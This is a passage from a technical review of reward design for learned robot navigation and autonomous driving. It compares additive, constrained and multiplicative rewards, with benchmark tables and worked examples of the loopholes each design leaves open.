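A large collision penalty in training can have the same effect, as with the NormGym networks that learned to wait. With JESSI's reward, ignoring progress and discounting, a robot that sets off with probability p of hitting somebody has an expected score of (1 − p) − 0.5p. This is more than the zero it gets for standing still as long as p is below two thirds. With a collision penalty of 50, the expected score is (1 − p) − 50p, which is positive only if p is below 2 per cent, and an untrained network collides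 far more often than that.

Van Der Meer and colleagues include several cautious robots in their comparison. DRA-MPPI is a planner that samples many paths and estimates the collision risk of each. DIR-SAFE is an earlier learned planner from the same group, and DWA is a classical planner that treats people like any other obstacle. The cluttered layouts contain walls and obstacles, while the open layout has people standing still in place of the obstacles. All figures are percentages.

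| Robot | Cluttered: success | Timeouts | Space compliance | Open: success | Timeouts | Space compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JESSI | 94.2 | 4.0 | 90.1 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 89.7 |
| DRA-MPPI | 79.6 | 18.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 95.2 |
| DIR-SAFE | 73.2 | 21.2 | 92.1 | 98.1 | 1.8 | 91.4 |
| DWA | 67.9 | 32.1 | 79.7 | 47.3 | 52.7 | 76.3 |

In the cluttered layouts, the robots that kept the most space from people ran out of time on about a fifth of their trips. In the open layout, DRA-MPPI kept even more space and almost always arrived. The effect of giving people space on how often a robot arrives therefore depends heavily on how much room there is to go around them. DWA froze most often and had the worst space compliance, so stopping alone does not keep a robot out of people's way.

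Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent both freezing and collisions with potential-based social shaping. They added a scaling factor to the potential that reduces the penalty per person as the number of neighbours grows. Without this factor, the social term would grow with each added neighbour and could outweigh the goal. They also gradually reduced the weight of the shaping during training.

The researchers trained the robot among 11 to 16 people in an arena 3 metres square and tested it with up to 21. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the goal without a collision.

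| Reward | 11 people | 15 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social shaping | 95.8 | 95.6 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| Shaping without the scaling factor | 97.8 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 80.4 |
| Shaping with the scaling factor | 96.2 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 86.4 |

Within the range of crowds used in training, shaping made no consistent difference. With 21 people, the full method gained 6.8 points, about twice the standard error across five seeds. ORCA, a geometric method given every person's exact position and velocity, scored 74.8 per cent and froze more often as the crowd grew.

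With the full method, the robot was stationary less than 1 per cent of the time. But the ablation results cover only collision-free success, so they do not show whether the robot would have frozen without the shaping. The potential also uses the exact positions of everyone in the simulator, which the robot can only partly observe, so Zhang and colleagues present the shaping only as an aid to training.

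### A reward for giving way

Sometimes stopping is the right thing to do. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, reward a robot for stopping when somebody is in front of it. The yield zone is a 90-degree sector that reaches 1.5 metres ahead. When a person is in it at distance d, the urgency is

u = (1.5 − d)/1.5

At 0.1 metres per second or less, the robot earns 0.1 × u per step. At a higher speed v, it loses 0.1 × u × v. The reward also suspends its usual speed bonus while anyone is in the zone.

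The reward divides collisions with people by whether the robot could have prevented them. A collision is active, with a penalty of 50 points, if the robot was moving faster than 0.1 metres per second and the person was in its yield zone. Any other contact with a person, such as someone walking into a stationary robot, is passive and has a penalty of 3.5 points. This reduces the pressure to freeze, because the robot no longer receives the full penalty for accidents it could avoid only by staying away from people altogether.

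The reward constants leave two loopholes. A robot that waits 0.75 metres in front of a stationary person earns 0.05 per step for yielding and loses 0.02 for the time, a net gain of 0.03. Over a full episode of 500 steps, that adds up to 15 points, which exceeds the 9-point penalty for running out of time. Loitering is not the best policy, since trained robots averaged up to about 20 points, but it still gives a positive score to a robot that cannot yet find a way through. The second loophole is that a passive collision ends the episode with a smaller penalty than a timeout, so a stuck robot would score better if somebody bumped into it.

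The best of the trained robots did not exploit either loophole much. It reached its goal on 95.1 per cent of trips, timed out on 0.7 per cent and had passive collisions on 0.9 per cent. It stopped on 32 per cent of the steps in which somebody was in its yield zone. DWA stopped on 65 per cent of such steps but timed out on a fifth of its trips, and Vaglio and colleagues suspect that it was sometimes freezing rather than yielding. They suspect the same of TAGD, a learned robot that stopped on 63 per cent of such steps, but the evidence is weaker because TAGD timed out on only 3.1 per cent of its trips.

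Robots trained with the same reward and almost the same network stopped at very different rates under different RL algorithms. The robot trained with PPO stopped on 32 per cent of the relevant steps, compared with 15 per cent for soft actor-critic and 5 per cent for truncated quantile critics. Vaglio and colleagues report no run without the yielding term, so its own effect is unknown.

### Setting a budget

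All these rewards require the designer to guess a weight, train a robot, look at its behaviour and guess again. Soualhi and colleagues describe their own term as a soft constraint, since it encourages compliance without guaranteeing it, and suggest constrained RL as the next step. In constrained RL, the designer chooses how much intrusion to allow, and the training program finds the weight. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general problem:

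maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected task reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, such as seconds spent in people's personal space, and d is the budget. The usual method turns this into an unconstrained problem with a multiplier λ:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy with λ fixed, and then adjusts λ. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026), a paper on robots that follow a person through a crowd, gives the adjustment as

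λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the robot exceeds its budget, the multiplier rises and intrusion becomes more expensive. If it stays below the budget, the multiplier falls.

The robot in the earlier example loses 0.1 points per second of travel and 0.5 per intrusion, so intruding raises its reward if it saves more than five seconds. Suppose the budget is 0.2 intrusions per trip and η is 0.5. If the robot averages 0.6 intrusions per trip in the latest batch, the multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.7, and an intrusion must now save more than seven seconds to raise the reward. If the next batch averages 0.5, the multiplier rises to 0.85. If the batch after that averages 0.1, it falls to 0.80.

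At any moment, the robot is still maximising a sum weighted by λ. If λ settles at 0.85, an intrusion that saves nine seconds still increases that sum, so the method does not rule out any particular intrusion. It does spare the designer a weight sweep, and it replaces a weight that means little outside one system with a limit that people can discuss, such as one intrusion in five trips.

### SoNIC and later systems

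Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to crowds in *SoNIC*. They limited the robot's intrusions into a buffer around each person, rather than its collision rate. Intrusions accumulate throughout a trip, so the robot gets feedback on each close approach, whereas a collision happens once, at the end, and gives little information about which earlier moves led to it. They report that limiting intrusions worked much better than limiting collisions.

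The buffer is larger around people whose movements are harder to predict, such as someone weaving about rather than walking steadily. The program predicts each person's next few positions, compares earlier predictions with where the person went, and adjusts its error estimate so that the person's true position falls within the estimated error at a chosen rate. Researchers call this adaptive conformal inference. The robot also receives the error estimates as part of its input.

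On CrowdNav, a standard simulated benchmark, SoNIC reached its goal on 96.93 per cent of trips. Yao and colleagues report that this was 11.67 per cent above the best earlier RL method, with 4.5 times fewer collisions and 2.8 times fewer intrusions into people's future paths. Safety and success improved together here because a collision counts as a failed trip. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, however, since SoNIC also has information about uncertainty that the earlier method lacked. Yao and colleagues also ran SoNIC on a real wheeled robot.

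Later systems refine the multiplier. The basic update keeps raising λ as long as the robot is over budget, so λ can overshoot and then swing back. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) damps these swings with a PID update, which responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. The person-following robot has a separate budget and multiplier for each of three costs. One multiplier can become negative, so it can push its cost up towards the target as well as down.

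### What an average permits

A budget on average cost does not limit the cost of any single trip. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two policies and a budget of 8. One policy earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the other earns 70 at a cost of 5. Only the second is within budget. But if the robot may switch between them from trip to trip, it can use the first on three trips in seven, for an average cost of 8 and an average reward of 78.6. The best solution under the budget therefore exceeds the limit on 43 per cent of trips.

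Adjusting the multiplier λ during training does not reliably produce this mixture. The two policies score equally when λ is 20/7, or about 2.86. Above that value, the policy with the lower constrained quantity scores better, and because it stays under the limit of 8, λ falls. Once λ drops below 20/7, the other policy scores better and exceeds the limit, so λ rises again. Training can alternate between the two indefinitely, and a designer who stops it at the wrong moment gets a robot that exceeds the limit on every trip. Similarly, on the lawn, a limit of 28.3 metres of grass selects a route that is not the unique best choice under any fixed penalty.

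An average also hides how intrusions are distributed across trips and people. A limit of 0.2 intrusions per trip on average allows one intrusion on every fifth trip, or ten on every fiftieth. It would also allow a robot to intrude mainly on people who walk slowly, if passing close to them saves the most time.

A very small budget may be impossible to meet. In Zhang and colleagues' densest test, 21 people shared 9 square metres. If they were spread evenly, an average of 1.5 people would be within 0.45 metres of the robot, so no policy could keep everyone outside that distance for a whole trip. The multiplier would keep rising, the task reward would stop mattering, and the robot would probably freeze. A budget loose enough for that crowd would hardly restrict a robot in a quiet corridor, so it is hard to choose one budget for all conditions.

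A limit of zero can turn into an ordinary fixed penalty. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the collision budget for a team of agents at zero and caps the multiplier. Since the cost cannot be negative, the multiplier never falls. If collisions continue, it reaches the cap and stays there, so the penalty weight no longer changes. The paper then varies the cap to trace the trade-off between the agents' task and their safety, which amounts to sweeping the weight of a fixed penalty.

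A penalty can fail if the robot gains more reward from a violation than the penalty takes away, and the designer may not know how large those gains will be on a real street. If the gains have a maximum, as in NormGym, a penalty above that maximum rules out the violation for any policy that maximises the reward, whereas a budget on an average does not. In a dense crowd, though, a penalty that high can teach the robot to stand still.

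An average is arguably the wrong thing to limit for collisions, and some designers restrict each action instead. JESSI uses the latest laser scan to rule out speeds and turns that would hit something. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested a simpler network with and without this restriction, although the restricted version also generated its actions differently. Collisions with obstacles fell from 12.6 to 1.5 per cent of trips, success rose from 86.3 to 92.9 per cent, and timeouts rose from 0.9 to 5.4 per cent. The restriction works for walls because they don't move. To apply it to people, the robot would have to predict where they will step next, and if it allowed for every step they might take, it would freeze again.

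## Learned driving: other ways to combine progress with rules

When a car learns to drive by RL with a reward that adds up separate terms, some amount of progress can offset the penalty for breaking any rule, as it can for robots. Driving researchers have found how to calculate some of these amounts from the reward, and have tried two designs that change them. In one, the car learns to make progress by imitation, and the reward covers only what it should avoid. The other multiplies progress by a penalty factor, or ends the trip at a violation.

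### Eight checks on a reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to those papers' authors for missing details. From this work they developed eight checks for a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

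| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of an outcome |
| Preference order | A trip scores higher than another that people agree is better |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than staying parked at a crash rate nobody would accept |
| Loopholes | Trained cars keep doing something undesirable that the reward pays for |
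| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that people care about |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tunes the reward until one algorithm drives well |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, end conditions, discount factor or step length |

The lawn reward without a grass term fails the fifth check.

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used shaping. One reward penalized lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Of the ten publications studied closely, eight clearly used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the real objective or discussed whether it could change the best policy. All eight teams that described their design process used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car drove acceptably.

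### The crash rate a reward accepts

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher, including one from a racing video game. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives a car 1 point per metre. The researchers estimate that it scores a car 501 points for crashing halfway through a 1-kilometre trip and 0 for never setting off.

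The other two rewards ranked the parked car higher, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of these rewards, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, trains a car to cross an intersection. The car gets 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for a collision, and loses 0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so a safe one scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1, and staying parked for the full 20 seconds allowed scores −1. The two options are therefore equal when

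p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

At this probability, the car completes about five crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels 0.11 kilometres per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one crossing in seven scores higher than one that stays parked.

For the same reward to favour driving only when the car averages more than 1,000 kilometres per collision, the collision penalty would have to be about 90,000 points. With such a penalty, an untrained car would probably learn to wait, as NormGym's networks did. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

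Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers roughly estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and distances, and they leave out discounting. Discounting matters little in the intersection example, where a factor of 0.99 per step gives about 0.14 kilometres per collision instead of 0.11. But comparing that example with ordinary driving is less fair, because an intersection is riskier than most stretches of road. The method evaluates the reward, not the trained car, which may crash far less often than the reward would allow.

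The reviewed rewards are several years old, but additive rewards are still in use. The safety terms in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are −3.5 for a collision, −0.75 for each step off the road and +0.5 for reaching the goal. Counting only these terms, driving scores higher than staying put if the car reaches the goal more than seven times for every collision.

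### What progress buys when terms add up

The original CARLA reward includes a sidewalk term equal to −2 times the change in how much of the car is on the sidewalk. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points and gets them back when it leaves. Without discounting, the net penalty is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a car that spends two seconds there loses about 0.36 points overall, which it can earn back with 36 centimetres of progress. A sidewalk shortcut that saves any appreciable time is therefore likely to raise the total reward. A lawn marked only in a potential has the same weakness.

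A penalty can also be too large relative to other penalties. The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), another system for CARLA, subtracts 20 points for each step in the wrong lane and 500 for a collision. At 20 steps per second, a car loses as many points in 1.25 seconds in the wrong lane as it does in a collision. A car that has to swerve into the oncoming lane for two seconds to avoid a crash would lose 800 points. A collision would also end the trip and the car would miss its later rewards, so swerving may still score higher, depending on how large those rewards are.

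Raising a penalty's weight does nothing if the violation never triggers the penalty. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes cars that learned by driving among copies of themselves. At intersections, the stop line for a red light covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the cars could avoid the red-light penalty by going around the line through the oncoming lane. They could do this even though the researchers had set every reward weight to the highest value used in training.

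Under an additive reward, then, a shortcut remains profitable whenever the value of the time saved exceeds the penalties that the violation triggers.

### Leaving progress to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) leave progress out of the reward in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. Their method, from the self-driving company Waymo, trains a policy to maximize both the total reward and the probability of choosing the actions that human drivers chose. The human driving data cover more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco.

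The reward has only two terms, and neither can be positive:

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

R_off-road = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The car loses points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge. This reward alone doesn't encourage the car to go anywhere. The car learns to drive from the imitation objective, along with whatever traffic rules the human drivers followed.

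The researchers tested their policies on 10-second scenes in which other road users repeated their recorded movements. They also picked out the hardest 1 per cent of scenes, which a trained classifier rated most likely to produce a collision or near miss. A scene counts as a failure if the vehicle collides or leaves the road. Progress is the distance travelled along the route as a share of the human driver's distance. The table gives percentages for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data.

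| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8 | 3.6 | 98.1 |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.2 | 2.5 | 96.6 |
| Reward only | 4.3 | 5.6 | 71.1 |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6 | 2.8 | 87.6 |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all scenes, it failed about as often and covered 9 percentage points less of the route. Here too, avoidance reduced the car's progress. When Lu and colleagues added a small progress reward, the car travelled much farther without a major loss of safety, but a large one made performance worse.

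In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue that this reward would fail without the imitation objective, because a car that never moved would get the best possible score in traffic that reacts to it. In Lu and colleagues' simulator, a parked car does not always score well, because the recorded vehicles don't react and may drive into it.

The reward gives no points for arrival, progress or speed, so the car gains nothing by cutting across a forbidden area to save time. Breaking a rule can still improve its score if doing so keeps the car away from something the reward penalises. For example, a car that passes half a metre from a double-parked van loses 0.5 points per step. If it moves another half a metre away and crosses the lane marking, it loses nothing, because no term in the reward concerns lanes.

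Lu and colleagues' analysis of 80 sampled scenarios provides some evidence of this. It lists 40 failures each for the combined method and for imitation in simulation. Seven of the combined method's failures were collisions after the car entered the wrong lane or merged badly, while the imitation policy had none. The imitation policy had more failures of the kinds the reward covers, with eight departures from the road compared with the combined method's two. Lu and colleagues attribute a small number of failures to the lack of a reward for following traffic rules. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with a policy that gains rewarded clearance by giving up some lane discipline, which is not rewarded.

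SocialNav's ablation did the reverse. Its reward kept an efficiency term but dropped the social one, and compliance fell below the level imitation had reached. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but both suggest that compliance with rules learned by imitation can fall when the reward leaves them out.

Later systems keep the policy close to its imitated starting point in other ways. *CLEAR* (2026) leaves a pretrained model's planned path in place and uses RL to learn corrections to it. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving challenge, freezes the imitation policy, trains about half a million added parameters, and penalises departures from the original policy. It selects trajectories using a score for collision avoidance, staying on drivable ground, progress and similarity to human driving. Its planner's training labels don't include traffic lights, and the report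 acknowledges that the car can therefore run a red light, but doesn't say how often this happens. At a red light, the score favours a car that keeps moving, and only the similarity term could indirectly favour stopping.

Another approach is to train the policy on pairs of trajectories in which the rejected one looks human but is unsafe, as *DriveDPO* (2025) does, according to *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026). A rule-based safety score decides which trajectories are unsafe, so one that breaks a rule the score doesn't cover can still be preferred. *DriveReward* (2026) instead adds a legality score and one other score to the reward. Safety improved for several models, while driving efficiency fell marginally.

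### Multiplying progress by a penalty

When a penalty multiplies the score for progress, the number of points lost depends on how high that score is. The driving score used with CARLA is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each violation. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) uses a factor of 0.6 for a collision. The table applies that factor to any violation on a fully completed route and compares the result with a fixed penalty of 40 points.

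| Violations | Score with factor 0.6 | Cost of the latest one | Score with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 14.4 | −20 |

When penalties are multiplied, each violation lowers the score by less than the one before, so a car that has already broken several rules loses few points by breaking another. With a factor of 0.6, some violations even raise the score. If an obstacle blocks the car halfway along its route, the car scores 50 by stopping there and 60 by breaking one rule to get past and then finishing. A violation raises the score whenever it increases route completion by a factor of more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and only a penalty factor of zero rules this out completely.

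Jaeger and colleagues built a training reward on the same principle, but most of their factors apply only to the progress the car makes while it is breaking the rule:

r = c × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Here c is the percentage of the route completed in one step, each p is a factor between 0 and 1, and T is a penalty at the end of the trip.

| Violation | Effect in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Driving on the sidewalk or in the oncoming lane | Progress counts for nothing |
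| Speeding | Factor falls to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit |
| Straying from the lane centre | Factor falls to 0 at the lane marking |
| On course to collide within 1 second | Factor of 0.5 for the next 50 seconds |
| Collision or running a red light | Trip ends, with a loss of 1 point |
| Leaving the road or running a stop sign | Trip ends |

The training routes are 1 kilometre long, so each metre is worth 0.1 points. A car that drives 30 metres in the oncoming lane loses 3 points. Running a red light ends the trip, so the car loses the points for the remaining distance plus 1 more. That is 91 points if it runs the light 100 metres into the route, but only 2 if it does so 10 metres before the end. Even near the end, running the light is a poor shortcut, because the car can't use the time it saved.

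When future rewards are discounted, a car can still score higher by taking some shortcuts despite the soft penalties. Jaeger and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second. Suppose a queue of traffic blocks the lane and the car could pass it by driving 100 metres in the oncoming lane. At 30 kilometres per hour this takes 12 seconds, during which the car earns no reward, but it also earns none while waiting. With a long road ahead, passing therefore scores higher if the queue would hold the car up for more than 12 seconds. A penalty factor of zero only removes the reward for the time the car spends breaking the rule. That is reasonable for getting past a broken-down lorry, but it also lets the car score higher by jumping a queue at a red light, as long as it gets back into its lane and stops at the line.

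While one factor is zero, breaking a second rule adds no penalty if the second factor applies only during the violation. A car in the oncoming lane loses nothing more by speeding, and it gains by getting back to its own lane sooner. It would still lose points for coming within a second of a collision, because that factor reduces its reward for progress over the next 50 seconds.

Ending the trip is also a weaker penalty when the car has little reward left to earn. Jaeger and colleagues saw this in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where every scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. Their cars drove aggressively to make short-term progress and gave less priority to avoiding collisions. The researchers corrected this with a bonus for every step the car survives, worth up to 60 of the 100 available points.

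### How well the multiplied reward works

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with the one from Roach, an earlier RL system for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and direction. A car trained with it learned to wait at green lights. Standing at a red light earns the full speed reward because the desired speed there is zero, and red lights in CARLA last a long time. The car therefore let the green phase pass and collected more points at the next red. The new reward avoids this problem because it gives at most 100 points per route and none for standing still.

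The table gives average driving scores over five training runs, with standard deviations. The batch size is the number of samples in each update.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, additive | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Multiplied progress | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With each reward at its better batch size, the difference is only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for the new reward comes from larger batches, where training with the additive reward got stuck on policies that hardly drove. Large batches let the researchers train on 300 million samples instead of 10 million, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. On the same test routes, Roach scored 22, the best imitation method 62, and a planner with hand-written rules 73. All these systems received exact information about the road and traffic from the simulator.

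No experiment kept everything else fixed and counted violations by type, so the scores do not show that multiplication makes cars obey rules better. An additive version did better in nuPlan. Jaeger and colleagues took time to collision, comfort and speed-limit compliance out of the product and added them to progress in the same proportions as in nuPlan's own score. With twice as much training data, the overall score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1. In CARLA, this reward did worse in preliminary experiments, because a stationary car gets a perfect score on all three added terms. In nuPlan, the car can't avoid driving, because it starts each scene at the human driver's speed.

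The nuPlan score combines both designs. It multiplies factors for collisions, drivable ground and driving direction by a weighted average of the other terms. In that average, progress has a weight of 5 and speed-limit compliance a weight of 4, so a car can raise its score by giving up one point of speed compliance for more than 0.8 points of progress. *CAR-VLA* (2026) uses a newer benchmark score that also combines factors with weighted terms.

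Neither way of combining terms helps with a rule that the designer leaves out. The nuPlan score does not account for red lights or stop signs, and Jaeger and colleagues left both out of their nuPlan reward, partly because recorded human drivers often appeared to run them. Under that reward, running a red light brings no penalty unless it leads to another violation.

### From roads to pavements

Multiplying progress by zero on grass would remove the incentive to cut across the lawn. The diagonal would lose all 50 of its progress points, far more than the 1.0 point it saves on the time penalty, while the pavement route would lose none. But the designer would also have to change how the reward measures progress. With signed progress, a robot could walk towards the goal on the pavement, back away over the grass without losing progress points, and earn the same points again. Route completion prevents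 this by rewarding each part of the route only once.

The factors also depend on information that is available on roads but often not on pavements. A driving simulator can look up the lane, the speed limit and the colour of the light at every step. A map of permitted ground could supply similar information about lawns and cycle lanes, but not about the space around people. Ending the trip at every intrusion would be impractical in a dense crowd, because an untrained robot would rarely get far enough to learn anything.

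Even on roads, Knox and colleagues found it hard to put a number on breaking the law, since the penalties include fines, lost time and imprisonment, and differ by region. They suggest expressing every term in money, so the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. Some of these values already exist, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned to a statistical life in 2020. No comparable figure exists for cutting in front of somebody on a pavement, and how much that offends may depend on the place and the person.

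With imitation, designers don't have to write such norms down, which makes Lu and colleagues' design attractive for pavements. But the robot would also copy the demonstrators' bad habits. Human drivers often exceed the speed limit on purpose, as Jaeger and colleagues note, and pedestrians cut across lawns. A designer could correct the lawn habit by adding an avoidance term for grass, but would have to notice the habit first.
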